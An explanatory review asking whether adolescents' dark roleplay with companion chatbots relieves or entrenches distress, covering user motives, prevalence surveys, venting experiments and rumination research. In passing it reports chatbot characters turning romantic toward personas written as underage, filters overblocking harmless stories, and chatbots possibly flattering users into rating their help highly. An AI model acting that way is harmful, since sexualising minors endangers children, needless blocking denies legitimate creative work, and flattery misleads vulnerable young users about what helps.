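# Does dark roleplay with chatbots relieve or entrench distress in adolescents?

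## What dark roleplay is and why adolescents do it

Dark roleplay is fiction about violence, abuse, loss, self-harm or despair that a person and a chatbot write together, turn by turn. The user plays one part and the chatbot supplies the rest. Adolescents do this mostly on companion chatbots, which are chatbots designed or used for ongoing social, emotional or character-based conversation. One of the best known is Character.AI, an American service where users have made more than 10 million characters.

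Some adolescents say these stories help them cope. Psychologists have reason to doubt this, because experiments on venting (expressing a negative emotion to get rid of it, without trying to change how one understands its cause) suggest that people usually still feel the emotion afterward. But several established therapies have patients deliberately return to painful scenes, with a guide, limits and an ending, so psychologists also have reason to take the claim seriously. A teenager's roleplay alone with a chatbot resembles both venting and these therapies, and which it resembles more depends a good deal on what the teenager wants from the story.

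### How chatbot roleplay works

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives. A character is a fictional figure that the chatbot is instructed, in ordinary prose, to play. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) explain that Character.AI users write these instructions as a name, a description, a definition and a greeting that opens the story. One 14-year-old in their study made a character called "fake friends", a trio who leave the user out. A greeting for that character might describe all three sitting at a lunch table with no free seat.

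The user can also write a persona, a description of the character they will play. The character may closely resemble the user or have nothing in common with them.

The user and the model then take turns writing the story. The user types dialogue in quotation marks and narration in italics. The software sends the model the character's description, the persona and as much of the conversation as will fit, and the model writes the next passage. One "character" can be a whole cast with a narrator, so a single chat can portray a school, a war or a family.

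This loop has no built-in ending, so the story continues until the user stops. Each request fits only a limited amount of text, so the early events of a long story drop out, and some users wrote journal entries into the plot to restore them. Users steer a dark story but don't fully control it. Minors complained to one another about characters who turned romantic uninvited, in some cases towards personas the user had written as underage. The platform's filters also often flagged tame material, such as a dragon attacking a village.

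Dark roleplay differs from asking a chatbot for advice, confiding in it out of character, or reading a novel. A teenager who asks what to do about a friend's silence speaks as themselves, about real events, and expects a recommendation. A teenager who confides describes a bad day and gets sympathy, without asking for advice or playing a part in a plot. A novel has a plot, but the reader has no part in it and can't change the events or the ending, because the author has already decided them.

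Adolescents move freely between these activities. A 14-year-old in Blake and colleagues' Discord community described making characters for roleplay and added, "Other times I came to them to rant and vent". The young person at the centre of a 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI had used a persona to talk to a *Game of Thrones* character, and the fantasy extended into deeply personal matters. Researchers who ask only about "support" or only about "roleplay" will therefore miss part of what adolescents do with chatbots.

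### What the users say they want

The same study gives the fullest account of motives. Blake and colleagues observed Character.AI's official server on Discord, a group-chat platform, between July 2024 and March 2025. They analysed 4,172 posts in which members introduced themselves, then sorted 148 posts by self-described minors into themes by hand. The 148 posts came from channels for feedback, feature requests and stories about characters.

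Half of the people who introduced themselves (2,088) gave an age between 13 and 17. Another 22 said they were under 13, 700 were adults, and 1,362 gave no age. Three quarters of those who gave an age were minors. Women and girls made up 35.1% of the whole group and non-binary users 26.8%, though the second figure includes everyone whose pronouns were not simply "she/her" or "he/him". Of the 13- to 17-year-olds, 15% volunteered a mental health concern, most often related to depression. Of the under-18s, 59% had made at least one character of their own, which means that much of the dark material originated with them.

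From the posts and the character descriptions the authors drew seven types of character.

| Type | What the character is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soother | Comfort and reassurance for everyday troubles | A "moving therapist" |
| Narrator | Running a story with many characters | A troupe of travelling actors |
| Trickster | Taboo, absurd or rule-breaking play | A mafia boss |
| Icon | Meeting or remixing a celebrity or a figure from a favourite series | The rapper Eminem |
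| Dark Soul | Painful, emotionally intense stories with morally complex figures | A gentle young man whom war has traumatised |
| Proxy | Acting out a relationship or grievance from real life | "Your annoying sister" |
| Mirror | Trying out versions of oneself | A clone of the user with superpowers |

Dark roleplay most obviously involves Dark Soul characters, but a user can also act out a massacre with a Trickster or replay a real humiliation with a Proxy. The type of character is also a poor guide to why someone wants the roleplay.

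Much of the violence is just for fun. One minor wanted a kidnapper character "for shits and giggles". Another wrote "I love being a mass murderer", and enjoyed the life sentence that followed. An older user wrote of a long childhood roleplay in which the characters were tortured: "I swear I only did it for fun, and it meant nothing." That user may remember the roleplay as more innocent than it was, but there is no reason to assume distress behind every grisly story.

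Boundary-testing overlaps with fun, but the user's aim is to find out what the character will put up with or what the filter will allow. Some users hurled insults or tried to make characters swear. One repeatedly struck a character with lightning. Others were annoyed when the game resisted ("please make villain bots actually evil"). Blake and colleagues compare this to children starving their characters in *The Sims* and interpret it as practice with power when little is at stake, though they do not consider all of it harmless.

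Some users seek out sadness, which they call "angst", a fan-fiction term for stories meant to hurt. One planned to use an "angst bot" to "cry myself to sleep" and gave boredom as the reason. Another expected to cry before school and explained that "you just gotta burst sometimes". Researchers who study chatbot safety tend to list emotional contagion, in which a character's mood spreads to the user, among the harms, but these users wanted that effect.

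Venting, by contrast, starts with a bad feeling the user already has. One user wrote, "Angst bots help me get out my anger." That fairly describes catharsis theory, the claim that expressing or watching an emotion discharges it, which experimenters have tested many times.

Other stories are based on real events. A 14-year-old preferred "family characters, because I have family issues". A 17-year-old created a foster care agent who speaks up for children's well-being. Another user gave characters mental health problems and explained, "I tend to project on my personas during RP" (roleplay). Turning events into a story at least offers a chance to see them differently, which is not the aim of venting. It is unclear from the posts whether anyone did.

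Blake and colleagues group these motives under three intents. Restoration is the search for comfort, release or escape. Exploration is creative experiment and testing limits. Transformation is working through difficult experiences, trying out identities and looking for meaning. A single Dark Soul can serve all three, since a user may vent at him, write a melodrama around him, or try to cheer him up and learn something from the attempt. Blake and colleagues therefore want platforms to judge a conversation by the user's intent rather than its subject matter.

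That would be hard to do, as their own material shows. They quote the line "I'm gonna enjoy hurting to this" first as an example of emotional release and later as an example of exploration, the writing of a dramatic story. Both readings are reasonable, and the user may have meant both.

The study is good evidence that these motives exist but weak evidence for anything more. People who post on a product's fan server are enthusiasts, and users upset by the stories may have left or kept quiet. Nobody verified the users' ages. The researchers could not interview them or see their chats, so they relied on what teenagers chose to tell their peers, who may reward a good joke more than an admission of despair. The 148 posts support a list of motives but not an estimate of how common each one is. The researchers also did not measure outcomes. The user who said the angst bots "get out" their anger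 believed that the bots brought relief, but did not indicate how long it lasted. The first author, who writes children's books and designs for a technology company, acknowledges a particular sensitivity to creativity and play. The setting has also changed, because Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025.

Teenagers outside the fan community describe AI companions somewhat differently. For *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) collected 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions. Of these, 1,489 came from general forums for teenagers, where casual users and sceptics also write. The researchers coded emotional support, roleplay, friendship and romance separately. Emotional support and personal advice came up most, in 31% of the teenagers' posts. The teenagers also raised risks, most often attachment and dependence (19%).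 The playful picture from Discord is therefore probably accurate for keen roleplayers but not for most other teenagers.

### How many adolescents do it

The available surveys measure chatbot uses related to dark roleplay, mostly emotional support, but not dark roleplay itself. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) cites a review that found published estimates of such use ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users.

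*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a RAND-led study, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 from a nationally representative panel in November 2025. It found that 19.2% had at some time asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The rate was higher among those aged 18 to 21 (24.1%) and about 16% among 12- to 17-year-olds (106 of 677, unweighted). Only 58.4% of the people invited took part, and those who declined may differ from those who answered.

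In *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) report that 2.7% of 24,132 students in England had used general-purpose AI for mental health support in the past year, based on a school survey between February and May 2025. The Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* gives a figure of 25% for nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales, about nine times as high.

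Okechukwu and colleagues attribute their low figure partly to how they framed the question. Researchers often ask what people use AI for, but they asked students where they had found mental health support and listed AI alongside websites and specialist services. A student who had told a chatbot about a bad day might not count that as mental health support. The only examples of AI were ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, none of them a companion chatbot, so a student who used only Character.AI could reasonably have skipped that option. The schools, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, were also not a random sample. Framing is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because the Youth Endowment Fund also asked about mental health support over the past year.

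The date of a survey also matters, because a figure from early 2025 is probably too low for late 2026. An earlier RAND survey, with slightly different wording, found 13.1%. Okechukwu and colleagues date that survey to February and March 2025, which would mean a rise of almost half in about nine months.

The choice of whom to count also changes the figure. Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI* reports a survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 by the criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, in which 49.2% of chatbot users had sought emotional or mental health support. Only 60.2% of the teenagers had used such a chatbot, so the share of all teenagers is about 30%. *How do teens really use AI companions?*, by Blake, Velloso and Carter, cites a Pew Research Center survey that put emotional support or advice at 12% and use "for fun" at 47%. The RAND team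 found seeking such support more common among girls and young women, while Hinduja and Patchin found it more common among boys.

The word "companion" is used most loosely of all. In *AI Companions Presentation*, Robb reports for the advocacy group Common Sense Media that 72% of 1,060 American teenagers had used AI companions. RAND researchers McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* that figures like this one may measure different behaviours, because each uses its own definition.

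The main source on violent roleplay is Aura, a company that sells parental monitoring software and so benefits when parents worry. Its 2025 report drew on data from over 3,000 children using its product. The Week's *The dark side of how kids are using AI* reports that 42% of the children used AI for companionship or roleplay, and that 37% of those took part in violent scenarios. Half of the violent conversations included sexual violence. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that roughly 16% of the monitored children had some violent roleplay or conversation. However, Axios' *AI companions* (2025) gives the 42% as a share of the time children spent with AI. If that is correct, the 16% estimate is invalid.

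The definition of violence is also broad. Futurism's *Kid Vicious* quotes it as including "themes of physical violence, aggression, harm, or coercion", which would cover a sword fight with goblins as well as a story about abuse. Violent conversations were most frequent at age 11, so many of these children were younger than the adolescents on Discord.

Aura later published a peer-reviewed study with the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, covering 3,363 monitored young people and more than 42,000 days of conversation. Its findings were less alarming. Young people used AI mainly as a tool, and the risks appeared particularly when a conversation turned into roleplay. Device records also show less use than self-reports do. Aura (2026) found that 26% of 6,488 monitored children aged 4 to 17 had used generative AI for at least three minutes, though the young children in the sample lower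 that figure.

Parents could not supply a better count. In the RAND survey, 63.3% of respondents who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. Berkane and colleagues found that parents wrote most about romantic and sexual use, and wrote much less about emotional support than teenagers did. Their explanation is that parents notice sexual messages when they read the log, and a habit of chatting all night shows up in other ways, but venting about a quarrel looks like any other conversation.

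In the American surveys that count all teenagers, the share who use chatbots for emotional support ranges from 12% to about 30%. For dark roleplay, we can safely say only that a minority do it, and nobody knows how large that minority is. In the English survey, students were more likely to turn to chatbots for support if they had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, had ever self-harmed, or were often lonely.

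### Relief now and relief later

Distress ranges from a passing bad mood to lasting symptoms of depression, anxiety or trauma. Relief is a fall in distress, but the term is of little use unless the period is specified. A girl who cries over a story at two in the morning may feel better half an hour later, but that doesn't show whether she will be less distressed in three weeks.

An activity can bring short-term relief without long-term benefit. Suppose the story eases her mood each time. She then has a reason to return to it after the next quarrel at home, but the quarrels continue as before, and she loses sleep and perhaps the habit of calling a friend. Her distress is entrenched if her bad spells grow longer or more frequent because of what she does to ease them. An activity can also hurt in the moment and help later, as some trauma therapies do. Or the good half-hour may have no lasting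 effect, which would be a fine result for someone who was only bored.

Users' ratings do not distinguish these cases. In the RAND survey, 91.7% of those who had sought advice called it somewhat or very helpful, but McBain and colleagues warn that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter people. In the English survey, 55.9% of those who rated the support called it helpful, yet 63.2% of users wanted more support than they had received. Neither question specified when users should have noticed a benefit.

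Whether dark roleplay relieves or entrenches distress may also depend on the user. Vulnerable users here are young people with current symptoms, a trauma history, suicidal thoughts or little support offline. A teenager who replays their family's violence every night brings distress that the story could relieve or entrench, so they have more to gain or lose than one who plays a mass murderer for a laugh and brings no distress to the story.

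Comparing adolescents who use chatbots with those who do not will not show whether chatbots relieve or entrench distress. In the English figures, distressed students were more likely to use chatbots in the first place, so users would look worse off even if the chatbots had no effect. Random assignment avoids this problem by letting chance decide who does the activity and who does something else. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike, and a later difference between them can be attributed to the activity.

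The size of that difference is the effect size, g. It is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

g = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If scores on a distress questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points and one group ends up 2 points below the other, the effect size is 0.2, which researchers call small. An 8-point gap gives 0.8, which they call large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the better group is less distressed than about 58% of the other group when the effect size is 0.2, and about 79% when it is 0.8. Each effect size applies only to the time when distress was measured, so the same experiment can produce a respectable effect after ten minutes and none after a month.

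A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from many studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This reduces the effect of chance in single experiments, but it cannot correct a flaw that all the studies share, and it can hide differences between people. If the average is close to zero, a reader can't tell from it alone whether an activity does almost nothing for anyone or helps most people slightly and sets a few back badly.

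## Venting anger

Psychologists have tested catharsis theory mostly on anger, usually by insulting people and then giving them something to hit. They have found little sign that hitting things helps, but the evidence that it does harm is much weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. Few of these experiments resemble a teenager writing a story.

### Two theories of venting

"Catharsis" comes from a Greek word for cleansing or purging. In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance* recounts Aristotle's view that an audience at a play relives painful feelings and so loses some of them. Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud brought the idea into medicine in the 1890s. While treating hysteria, a diagnosis then given to patients with nervous outbursts, they proposed that patients had to discharge the emotion left over from a trauma. *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman,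 2002) quotes their view that when another person had caused the trauma, only "an adequate reaction like revenge" would discharge the emotion.

This led to the hydraulic model of anger, in which frustration produces anger that builds up like fluid under pressure in a closed system. According to the model, people eventually explode unless they let a little out now and then. If the model is right, someone who vents should feel less angry afterwards and behave less aggressively. What they hit should also matter little, since any outlet lowers the pressure.

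The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz offered a rival account, cognitive neoassociation theory, which treats memory as a network. An insult produces an unpleasant feeling, which stirs up thoughts, memories and bodily reactions connected with fighting and with running away. People experience the fighting reactions as anger and the fleeing reactions as fear. Aggressive thoughts are linked to one another, to emotions and to urges to act, so activating one activates its neighbours. A boy who punches a pillow while picturing a former friend therefore reactivates the whole network. On this account, his anger should last longer or grow, whereas it would fade if he thought about something else.

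People who hit something while thinking about whoever insulted them should end up calmest under catharsis theory but angriest under Berkowitz's theory.

### The punching-bag experiment

Early results seemed to contradict the idea of catharsis. In 1959, R. H. Hornberger had an accomplice insult participants, then let half of them pound nails for ten minutes. Those who pounded nails were more hostile to the accomplice afterwards than those who did not. But the experiment could not separate the effect of hitting from the effect of thinking about the insult, which Bushman later set out to do.

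Bushman recruited 300 men and 300 women from psychology courses at Iowa State University. Each wrote a paragraph on abortion, which the experimenter took away, supposedly to show to another participant, who did not exist. The essay came back with ratings of −8 to −10 on a scale from −10 to +10 and a handwritten note: "This is one of the worst essays I have read!"

Chance then decided which of three things each student did:

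- 200 students put on boxing gloves and hit a 70-pound punching bag for as long and as hard as they liked, while looking at a photograph of their supposed critic and thinking about that person. Bushman called this the rumination group.
- 200 hit the same bag while looking at a photograph of someone exercising and thinking about getting fit (the distraction group).
- 200 sat quietly for two minutes while the experimenter pretended to fix the critic's computer (the control group).

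Afterwards the students rated from 1 to 5 how well 15 words such as "angry" and "furious" described them at that moment, so anger scores could range from 15 to 75. They also played a 25-round reaction game against the critic, in which the loser of each round heard a blast of noise. The students chose how loud and long the critic's blasts would be, and Bushman combined the two choices into an aggression score on which zero is roughly the average for all the students. Half the students rated their mood before the game and half after, which made no difference to the results.

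| Average score (standard deviation) | Sat quietly | Hit the bag, thought of fitness | Hit the bag, thought of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 26.25 (10.98) | 27.32 (10.88) | 29.78 (11.56) |
| Aggression | −0.21 (1.27) | 0.01 (1.39) | 0.21 (1.54) |
| Positive mood | 29.61 (7.34) | 29.71 (7.86) | 30.11 (8.23) |

The students who hit the bag while thinking about their critic were the angriest. They scored about 3.5 points higher on anger than those who sat quietly (an effect size of 0.31) and about 2.5 points higher than those who hit the bag while thinking about fitness (0.22). They were also more aggressive than the quiet group (0.30). Chance could explain the difference in anger between the fitness and quiet groups. The fitness group's aggression fell between that of the other two groups, but chance could explain both gaps. Harder exercise does not explain why the students thinking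 about their critic were angrier than the fitness group, because they hit the bag less often, 112 times on average against 128.

This result counts against catharsis theory, because the people who should have been calmest were the least calm. Bushman concluded that venting is like "using gasoline to put out a fire", but that goes further than the data, because the students rated their anger only once, after the activity. Anger may have fallen in all three groups, and fallen most slowly among those who kept thinking about the critic. Even that group was not very angry, since its average of 29.78 across 15 words is about 2 per word, which meant "a little" on the rating scale.

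The experiment also lacked a group that sat still and thought about the critic, so it cannot show whether punching added anything to the thinking. Since punching alone did little to anger, the thinking probably did most of the damage. That is worrying for dark roleplay, in which nobody hits anything but a user can go over an injury for hours. (Rumination, the repetitive and passive dwelling on distress and its causes, has a larger literature of its own in depression.)

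Only 6% of the male students and 1% of the female students had ranked hitting the bag first among ten activities, and venting might work better for people who choose it and believe in it. Bushman, Baumeister and Stack had tested belief in 1999. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, they gave insulted participants a message claiming that aggressive action is a good way to relax and reduce anger, then let half of them hit a punching bag for two minutes. Hitting the bag led to more aggression even among people the message had primed to believe in catharsis, according to *"Blowing Off Steam" May Not Reduce Anger*, a news account of the study. The message also made people keener to hit the bag.

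Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips later found that people who believe in venting do more of it when angry. According to In-Mind, they also found that these people feel worse after aggressing than people who do not believe in venting. So a teenager's confidence that a violent story will relieve their anger helps explain why they open the app, but is poor evidence that the story will help.

### The average effect of venting

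One experiment with American students is not enough to settle the question. Kjærvik and Bushman (2024), in *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, pooled 154 research reports covering 10,189 participants. They sorted activities by whether they lower or raise arousal, which is bodily activation such as a faster heartbeat and tense muscles. Meditation, slow breathing and muscle relaxation lower it, while running, cycling and hitting things raise it. In the review, a negative effect size means less anger, hostility or aggression.

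Activities that lower arousal had an average effect of g = −0.63, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true average) from −0.82 to −0.43. Activities that raise arousal had almost no effect on average (g = −0.02, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.09).

Results varied widely around that average. Individual effects ranged from −2.20, a huge reduction in anger, to 3.10, an even larger increase, and slightly more than half were reductions. Jogging made people angrier (0.71), while ball sports (−0.36) and physical education classes (−0.30) left them less angry. Kjærvik and Bushman suggest that play brings positive emotions, which might also apply to a playful roleplayed fight with a goblin army, though none of these studies tested that. The ball sports figure is based on only seven effects, and the reviewers found considerable publication bias and outliers when they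 split the arousal-raising studies by activity.

The review counted activities such as hitting punching bags, paintball and rage rooms as aggressive. Their average effect on anger was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.05. For punching or kicking an object, it was −0.13, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.03, based on seven effects. Both averages lean slightly towards less anger, but both intervals include zero, so the pooled evidence shows neither benefit nor harm from venting. VCU Magazine's *Anger mismanagement* reports Kjærvik's own summary that hitting objects appeared neither to reduce nor to increase anger.

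Kjærvik still thinks venting may do harm over time. People who punch and scream when angry are "actually practicing doing that in the future", she told the magazine. This claim about entrenchment is plausible, but the review contains little that could test it. Among activities that raise arousal, a larger number of sessions was associated with slightly less anger. However, most of those sessions were ordinary exercise, so they provide little evidence about the effects of rehearsing an attack.

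In Bushman's study, people who hit a punching bag ended up angrier than the control group, yet the pooled average shows no difference. The comparison each study used may partly explain this. Studies that compared people who did the activity with people who did something else had an average effect of 0.08, while those that compared the same people before and after had an average effect of −0.18. Anger usually fades with time, so before-and-after results can include a drop that would have happened without the activity. The overall average may therefore make venting look slightly better than it is.

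A larger problem is that most participants had no recent reason to be angry. Only 23 of the 146 effects for arousal-raising activities came from people the researchers had provoked. The average for those 23 was −0.07, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.20, which is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

Provocation also weakened the effect of calming activities. The average effect was −0.22 among provoked people, with an interval from −0.45 to just above zero, and −0.68 among unprovoked people. Kjærvik and Bushman write that lowering arousal worked even when participants were provoked, but this result is borderline and rests on 18 effects. For a provoked teenager, such as one who has just read a cruel group chat, the evidence only weakly favours slow breathing over hitting a pillow, since the two intervals for provoked people overlap a good deal.

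### Anger aimed at the person responsible

Russell Geen and Michael Quanty reviewed the experiments on catharsis in 1977 and concluded that venting does not reduce aggression and may increase it. Bushman reports that they made an exception for bodily arousal, which can fall when people express their anger directly at the person who provoked them, provided they do not expect that person to retaliate. Attacking a substitute, such as a pillow, does not have this effect.

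The exception is narrow because it concerns blood pressure rather than anger, and someone may feel physically calmer while still hating the person they have hurt. But it makes the punching-bag studies harder to cite against all forms of venting, because a punching bag is exactly the kind of substitute that Geen and Quanty expected to bring no relief.

Vladimir Konečni, a psychologist who ran some of the early experiments, has made this point for decades. In *Revenge* (2012), he complained that a major discussion of revenge had omitted dozens of relevant experiments from the 1960s and 1970s, perhaps because they were mistaken for "catharsis" research. Typically, the experimenter's accomplice insulted the participants, some of whom could then give the accomplice what they believed were electric shocks. Konečni found that angry people who had retaliated were less aggressive towards the same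 person afterwards than equally angry people who had not.

He did not recommend it. He reasoned that if hurting someone brings quick relief, people will do it sooner the next time, with less provocation and eventually without being angry at all. In this account, relief within minutes causes the later entrenchment, so an experiment that ends after an hour would record only the relief.

Others doubt that revenge brings even quick relief. If venting fails to dissolve hostility in general, it is unclear why revenge should dissolve the anger from one particular offence, according to an article from the Association for Psychological Science. Konečni would answer that revenge differs from venting because only revenge reaches the offender. When VCU Magazine interviewed Kjærvik in 2024, she was working on a meta-analysis of whether retaliation brings any emotional release.

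Denzler, Förster and Liberman (2008), in *How goal-fulfillment decreases aggression*, explain the difference by whether the person's goal has been met. They argue that someone who wants to hurt a particular offender keeps aggressive thoughts ready until doing so, and that the mind then suppresses those thoughts to make room for other goals. Hitting a bag leaves the goal unmet. They accept that aggressive acts usually lead to more aggression, and they apply their explanation directly to Bushman's experiment, in which the students still had not harmed their critic when they stopped punching.

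Their first experiment is unusually close to dark roleplay, because the revenge took place in a story. Some of the 91 participants imagined catching their partner cheating with their best friend, while a control group imagined a surprise birthday party. Some of the betrayal group then imagined taking revenge, and others imagined trying and failing. Later, some stabbed a voodoo doll that stood for the friend. At each stage the researchers timed how quickly participants recognised aggressive words, since people recognise a word faster when related thoughts are active. Imagining the betrayal made aggressive thoughts more active, and imagined or symbolic revenge made them less so. In a second experiment, a peaceful resolution had a similar effect, and participants also behaved less aggressively once the goal was met. In a third, aggressive acts that did not meet the goal made aggressive thoughts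 more active.

This is weak evidence of relief, because reaction times to words measure which thoughts are active, not how a person feels. The In-Mind article, which draws on the same research programme, predicts that negative feelings will increase after revenge even as aggressive thoughts subside. The supporting studies also come mostly from one group of collaborators, so other researchers need to repeat them. One of these studies, *He just wants to play* (2011), found that a trailer for a violent computer game made aggressive thoughts less active when it served the viewer's goal of venting anger.

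Another objection, made in *Psychological Self-Help*, is that researchers apply "catharsis" to almost any expression of emotion, or even to watching one, and then declare all of it useless. On this view, hitting a bag while thinking about a rude student is hardly what a therapist means by catharsis. The objection is fair if someone cites Bushman against therapy, but it misses his target, which was popular advice. He quotes a self-help book that tells angry readers to imagine a person's face on a pillow and punch it "with all the frenzy you can", and his rumination group did very nearly that.

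### From punching bags to stories

Almost all of this evidence concerns anger, while much dark roleplay is about loss, fear or loneliness. The difference matters because anger, as Kjærvik and Bushman point out, pushes people to approach and confront, whereas sadness and fear push them to withdraw. Someone hitting a punching bag rehearses an attack, but a girl who cries over a deathbed scene she has written does not. The findings on anger may therefore not apply to her, though that doesn't mean that crying helps.

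The participants were also mostly older than the users on Discord. Bushman studied undergraduates, and the average age in the review's arousal-raising studies was 24. Across those studies, a sample ten years older would have an effect size only about 0.01 higher. That is mildly reassuring for applying the findings to teenagers, but comparing the average ages of whole samples could miss an effect specific to 14-year-olds. One result is also less reassuring. Arousal-raising activities made college students angrier (0.33) and everyone else slightly less angry (−0.18). Kjærvik and Bushman suggest that students may be more stressed. Another possibility is that student samples more often came from laboratories, where the average effect was higher than in schools and other everyday settings.

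Most of the venting was physical, too. The reviewers searched for studies of writing, journaling and trolling, but every arousal-raising activity for which they give a separate result is a form of exercise or hitting. The limited evidence on verbal venting is not encouraging. Macmillan's *Anger*, a textbook chapter, describes a study in which workers were given a chance to voice hostility towards their company. On a later questionnaire, they expressed more hostility than colleagues who had talked about neutral topics. Because they vented in words to a listener, they are a better match for a teenager typing to a chatbot than the people who exercised or hit things, though they were complaining about real events rather than invented ones.

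Experiments with fiction have had conflicting results. In a thesis, Mueller (1976) describes an experiment by Seymour Feshbach in which angry people who watched a violent film were less aggressive afterwards than angry people who watched a neutral one. Feshbach credited catharsis through fantasy. The psychologist Albert Bandura replied that the film had only distracted the viewers from their anger, so any absorbing film might have worked as well. Mueller knew of no other laboratory study that had found a reduction in aggression.

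The closest experiment to an angry roleplay is *Imagery rescripting of interpersonal transgressions* (Twardawski and Syuleyman, 2025), in which 271 adults imagined someone they knew ridiculing them in front of others. An audio recording then guided them through a new version of events, in which they either took revenge or forgave the person. Those who imagined revenge reported more aggressive inclinations, more negative emotion and less sense that justice had been done than those who imagined forgiveness, but the two groups felt equally empowered. Without a group that imagined neither, the experiment cannot show whether imagining revenge did harm or imagining forgiveness helped. The insult was also imaginary.

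Twardawski and Syuleyman review conflicting findings on imagined revenge. In one study, violent revenge fantasies did not change participants' anger, but the participants had only watched strangers suffer on film. When participants took the victim's place, aggressive imagery increased their aggressive inclinations. Users who write themselves into the story as the victim are in the same position as these participants.

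None of the punching-bag experiments gave people a partner who answered back, and the reply may matter a good deal. The experiment in *What makes revenge sweet* varied whether an offender suffered through revenge or bad luck, and whether the offender signalled that they understood why. According to In-Mind, revenge reduced aggressive thoughts only when the offender showed that understanding. A chatbot character can say that it understands, but it is unclear whether a character playing a bully counts as the provoker.

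## Brooding, confiding and writing

People who are sad, ashamed or worried usually go over what happened in their heads, tell a friend or write it down, and seldom hit things. Each of these three responses can ease distress or prolong it, and how much feeling a person expresses predicts the outcome poorly. Whether the person comes to see the cause of the feeling differently seems to matter more.

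### Rumination

The psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema argued that a low mood lasts longer when people respond to it by ruminating. A girl who has fallen out with a friend might spend the evening asking herself why she feels so awful and what is wrong with her. She never decides whether to ring the friend, so she faces the same questions the next evening.

Surveys alone can't show that brooding makes people sadder, since sad people have more to brood about. Nolen-Hoeksema and Jannay Morrow therefore devised a way to produce rumination in the laboratory, which *The Potential of Wearable Sensors for Detecting Cognitive Rumination* describes. Participants spend eight minutes on 45 deliberately neutral prompts, such as "think about what your feelings might mean". Nolen-Hoeksema reasoned that people who were already low would respond with gloomy thoughts and feel worse, and many experiments have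 supported this. A comparison group thinks about something impersonal, such as "the shape of a large black umbrella" in the version used in *The impact of rumination on fibromyalgia pain after physical activity*.

Researchers have adapted the task for adolescents. In *Malleability of rumination*, each adolescent listed four painful memories, including a sad family event and a failure. Two weeks later, in a brain scanner, they pictured the events and thought about what their feelings meant. Between rounds, they thought about things like a row of shampoo bottles.

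These experiments help with a question the punching-bag study left open, because their participants did not hit anything. Sitting still and thinking was enough to worsen a low mood. But the experiments measure mood within minutes, so they cannot show whether distress becomes entrenched over weeks or months.

The evidence over longer periods comes from questionnaires. EMJ's *Rumination Linked to Depression in Adolescents* reports a 2026 meta-analysis by Tao and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.61 between rumination and depression. Correlations range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship, so 0.61 is strong. Some of this correlation is probably circular, because rumination questionnaires ask how often people think about feeling sad, and depressed people feel sad more often.

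*Subtypes of rumination in adolescence* partly avoids this problem by following 168 adolescents (average age 13.6) over time. It also separates brooding, which is passive and gloomy, from reflection, a deliberate attempt to understand one's feelings. Brooding predicted later symptoms of depression, particularly among girls, but reflection did not. So a teenager who spends an hour thinking about a miserable event is not necessarily making things worse.

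### Co-rumination

Adolescents also brood together by going over problems again and again, which is called co-rumination. The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the idea in 2002 to connect research on friendship and coping. Friendship studies had found that confiding brings people closer, while coping studies had found that dwelling on bad feelings causes emotional trouble. Rose gave questionnaires to 608 children and adolescents. Those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls co-ruminated more than boys.

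Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007) followed young people over time and found that co-rumination predicted closer friendships, but among girls it also predicted rising symptoms. A girl who co-ruminates has little reason to stop, because her friendship is improving.

The friend may suffer too. *Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships* followed 274 pairs of friends for six months and found that depression spread from one friend to the other. Co-rumination, but not ordinary confiding, helped to explain the spread.

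Later research suggests the danger is smaller. Dong, Qi and Zhao (2025), in *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms*, pooled 66 studies of 27,794 children, adolescents and young adults. The average correlation was 0.128 (95% confidence interval 0.106 to 0.150), so co-rumination accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depressive symptoms. The link was weaker in adolescents than in undergraduates and adults.

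That average mostly compares one person with another, so it can't show whether a particular girl feels worse in the months when she co-ruminates more than usual. *Modeling Heterogeneity in the Simultaneous Emotional Costs and Social Benefits of Co-Rumination* (2021) looked at this in 1,504 adolescents, who answered questionnaires seven times over four years. When they co-ruminated more than usual, the average adolescent had more symptoms of anxiety and depression and also felt closer to friends. But for some adolescents only the symptoms increased, and for others only the closeness did.

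*More benefits than costs* (2026) examined a similar question in 510 Dutch adolescents over four rounds and got a different answer. Adolescents who generally co-ruminated more were more depressed than others. But when individuals co-ruminated more than usual, their friendships were better and their depressive symptoms were no higher. Co-ruminating more than usual also did not predict either one in the next round. The 2021 study had more people and more rounds, so it was better able to detect a small effect. Even so, it is hard to justify telling a typical adolescent that talking problems over with a friend will make them depressed.

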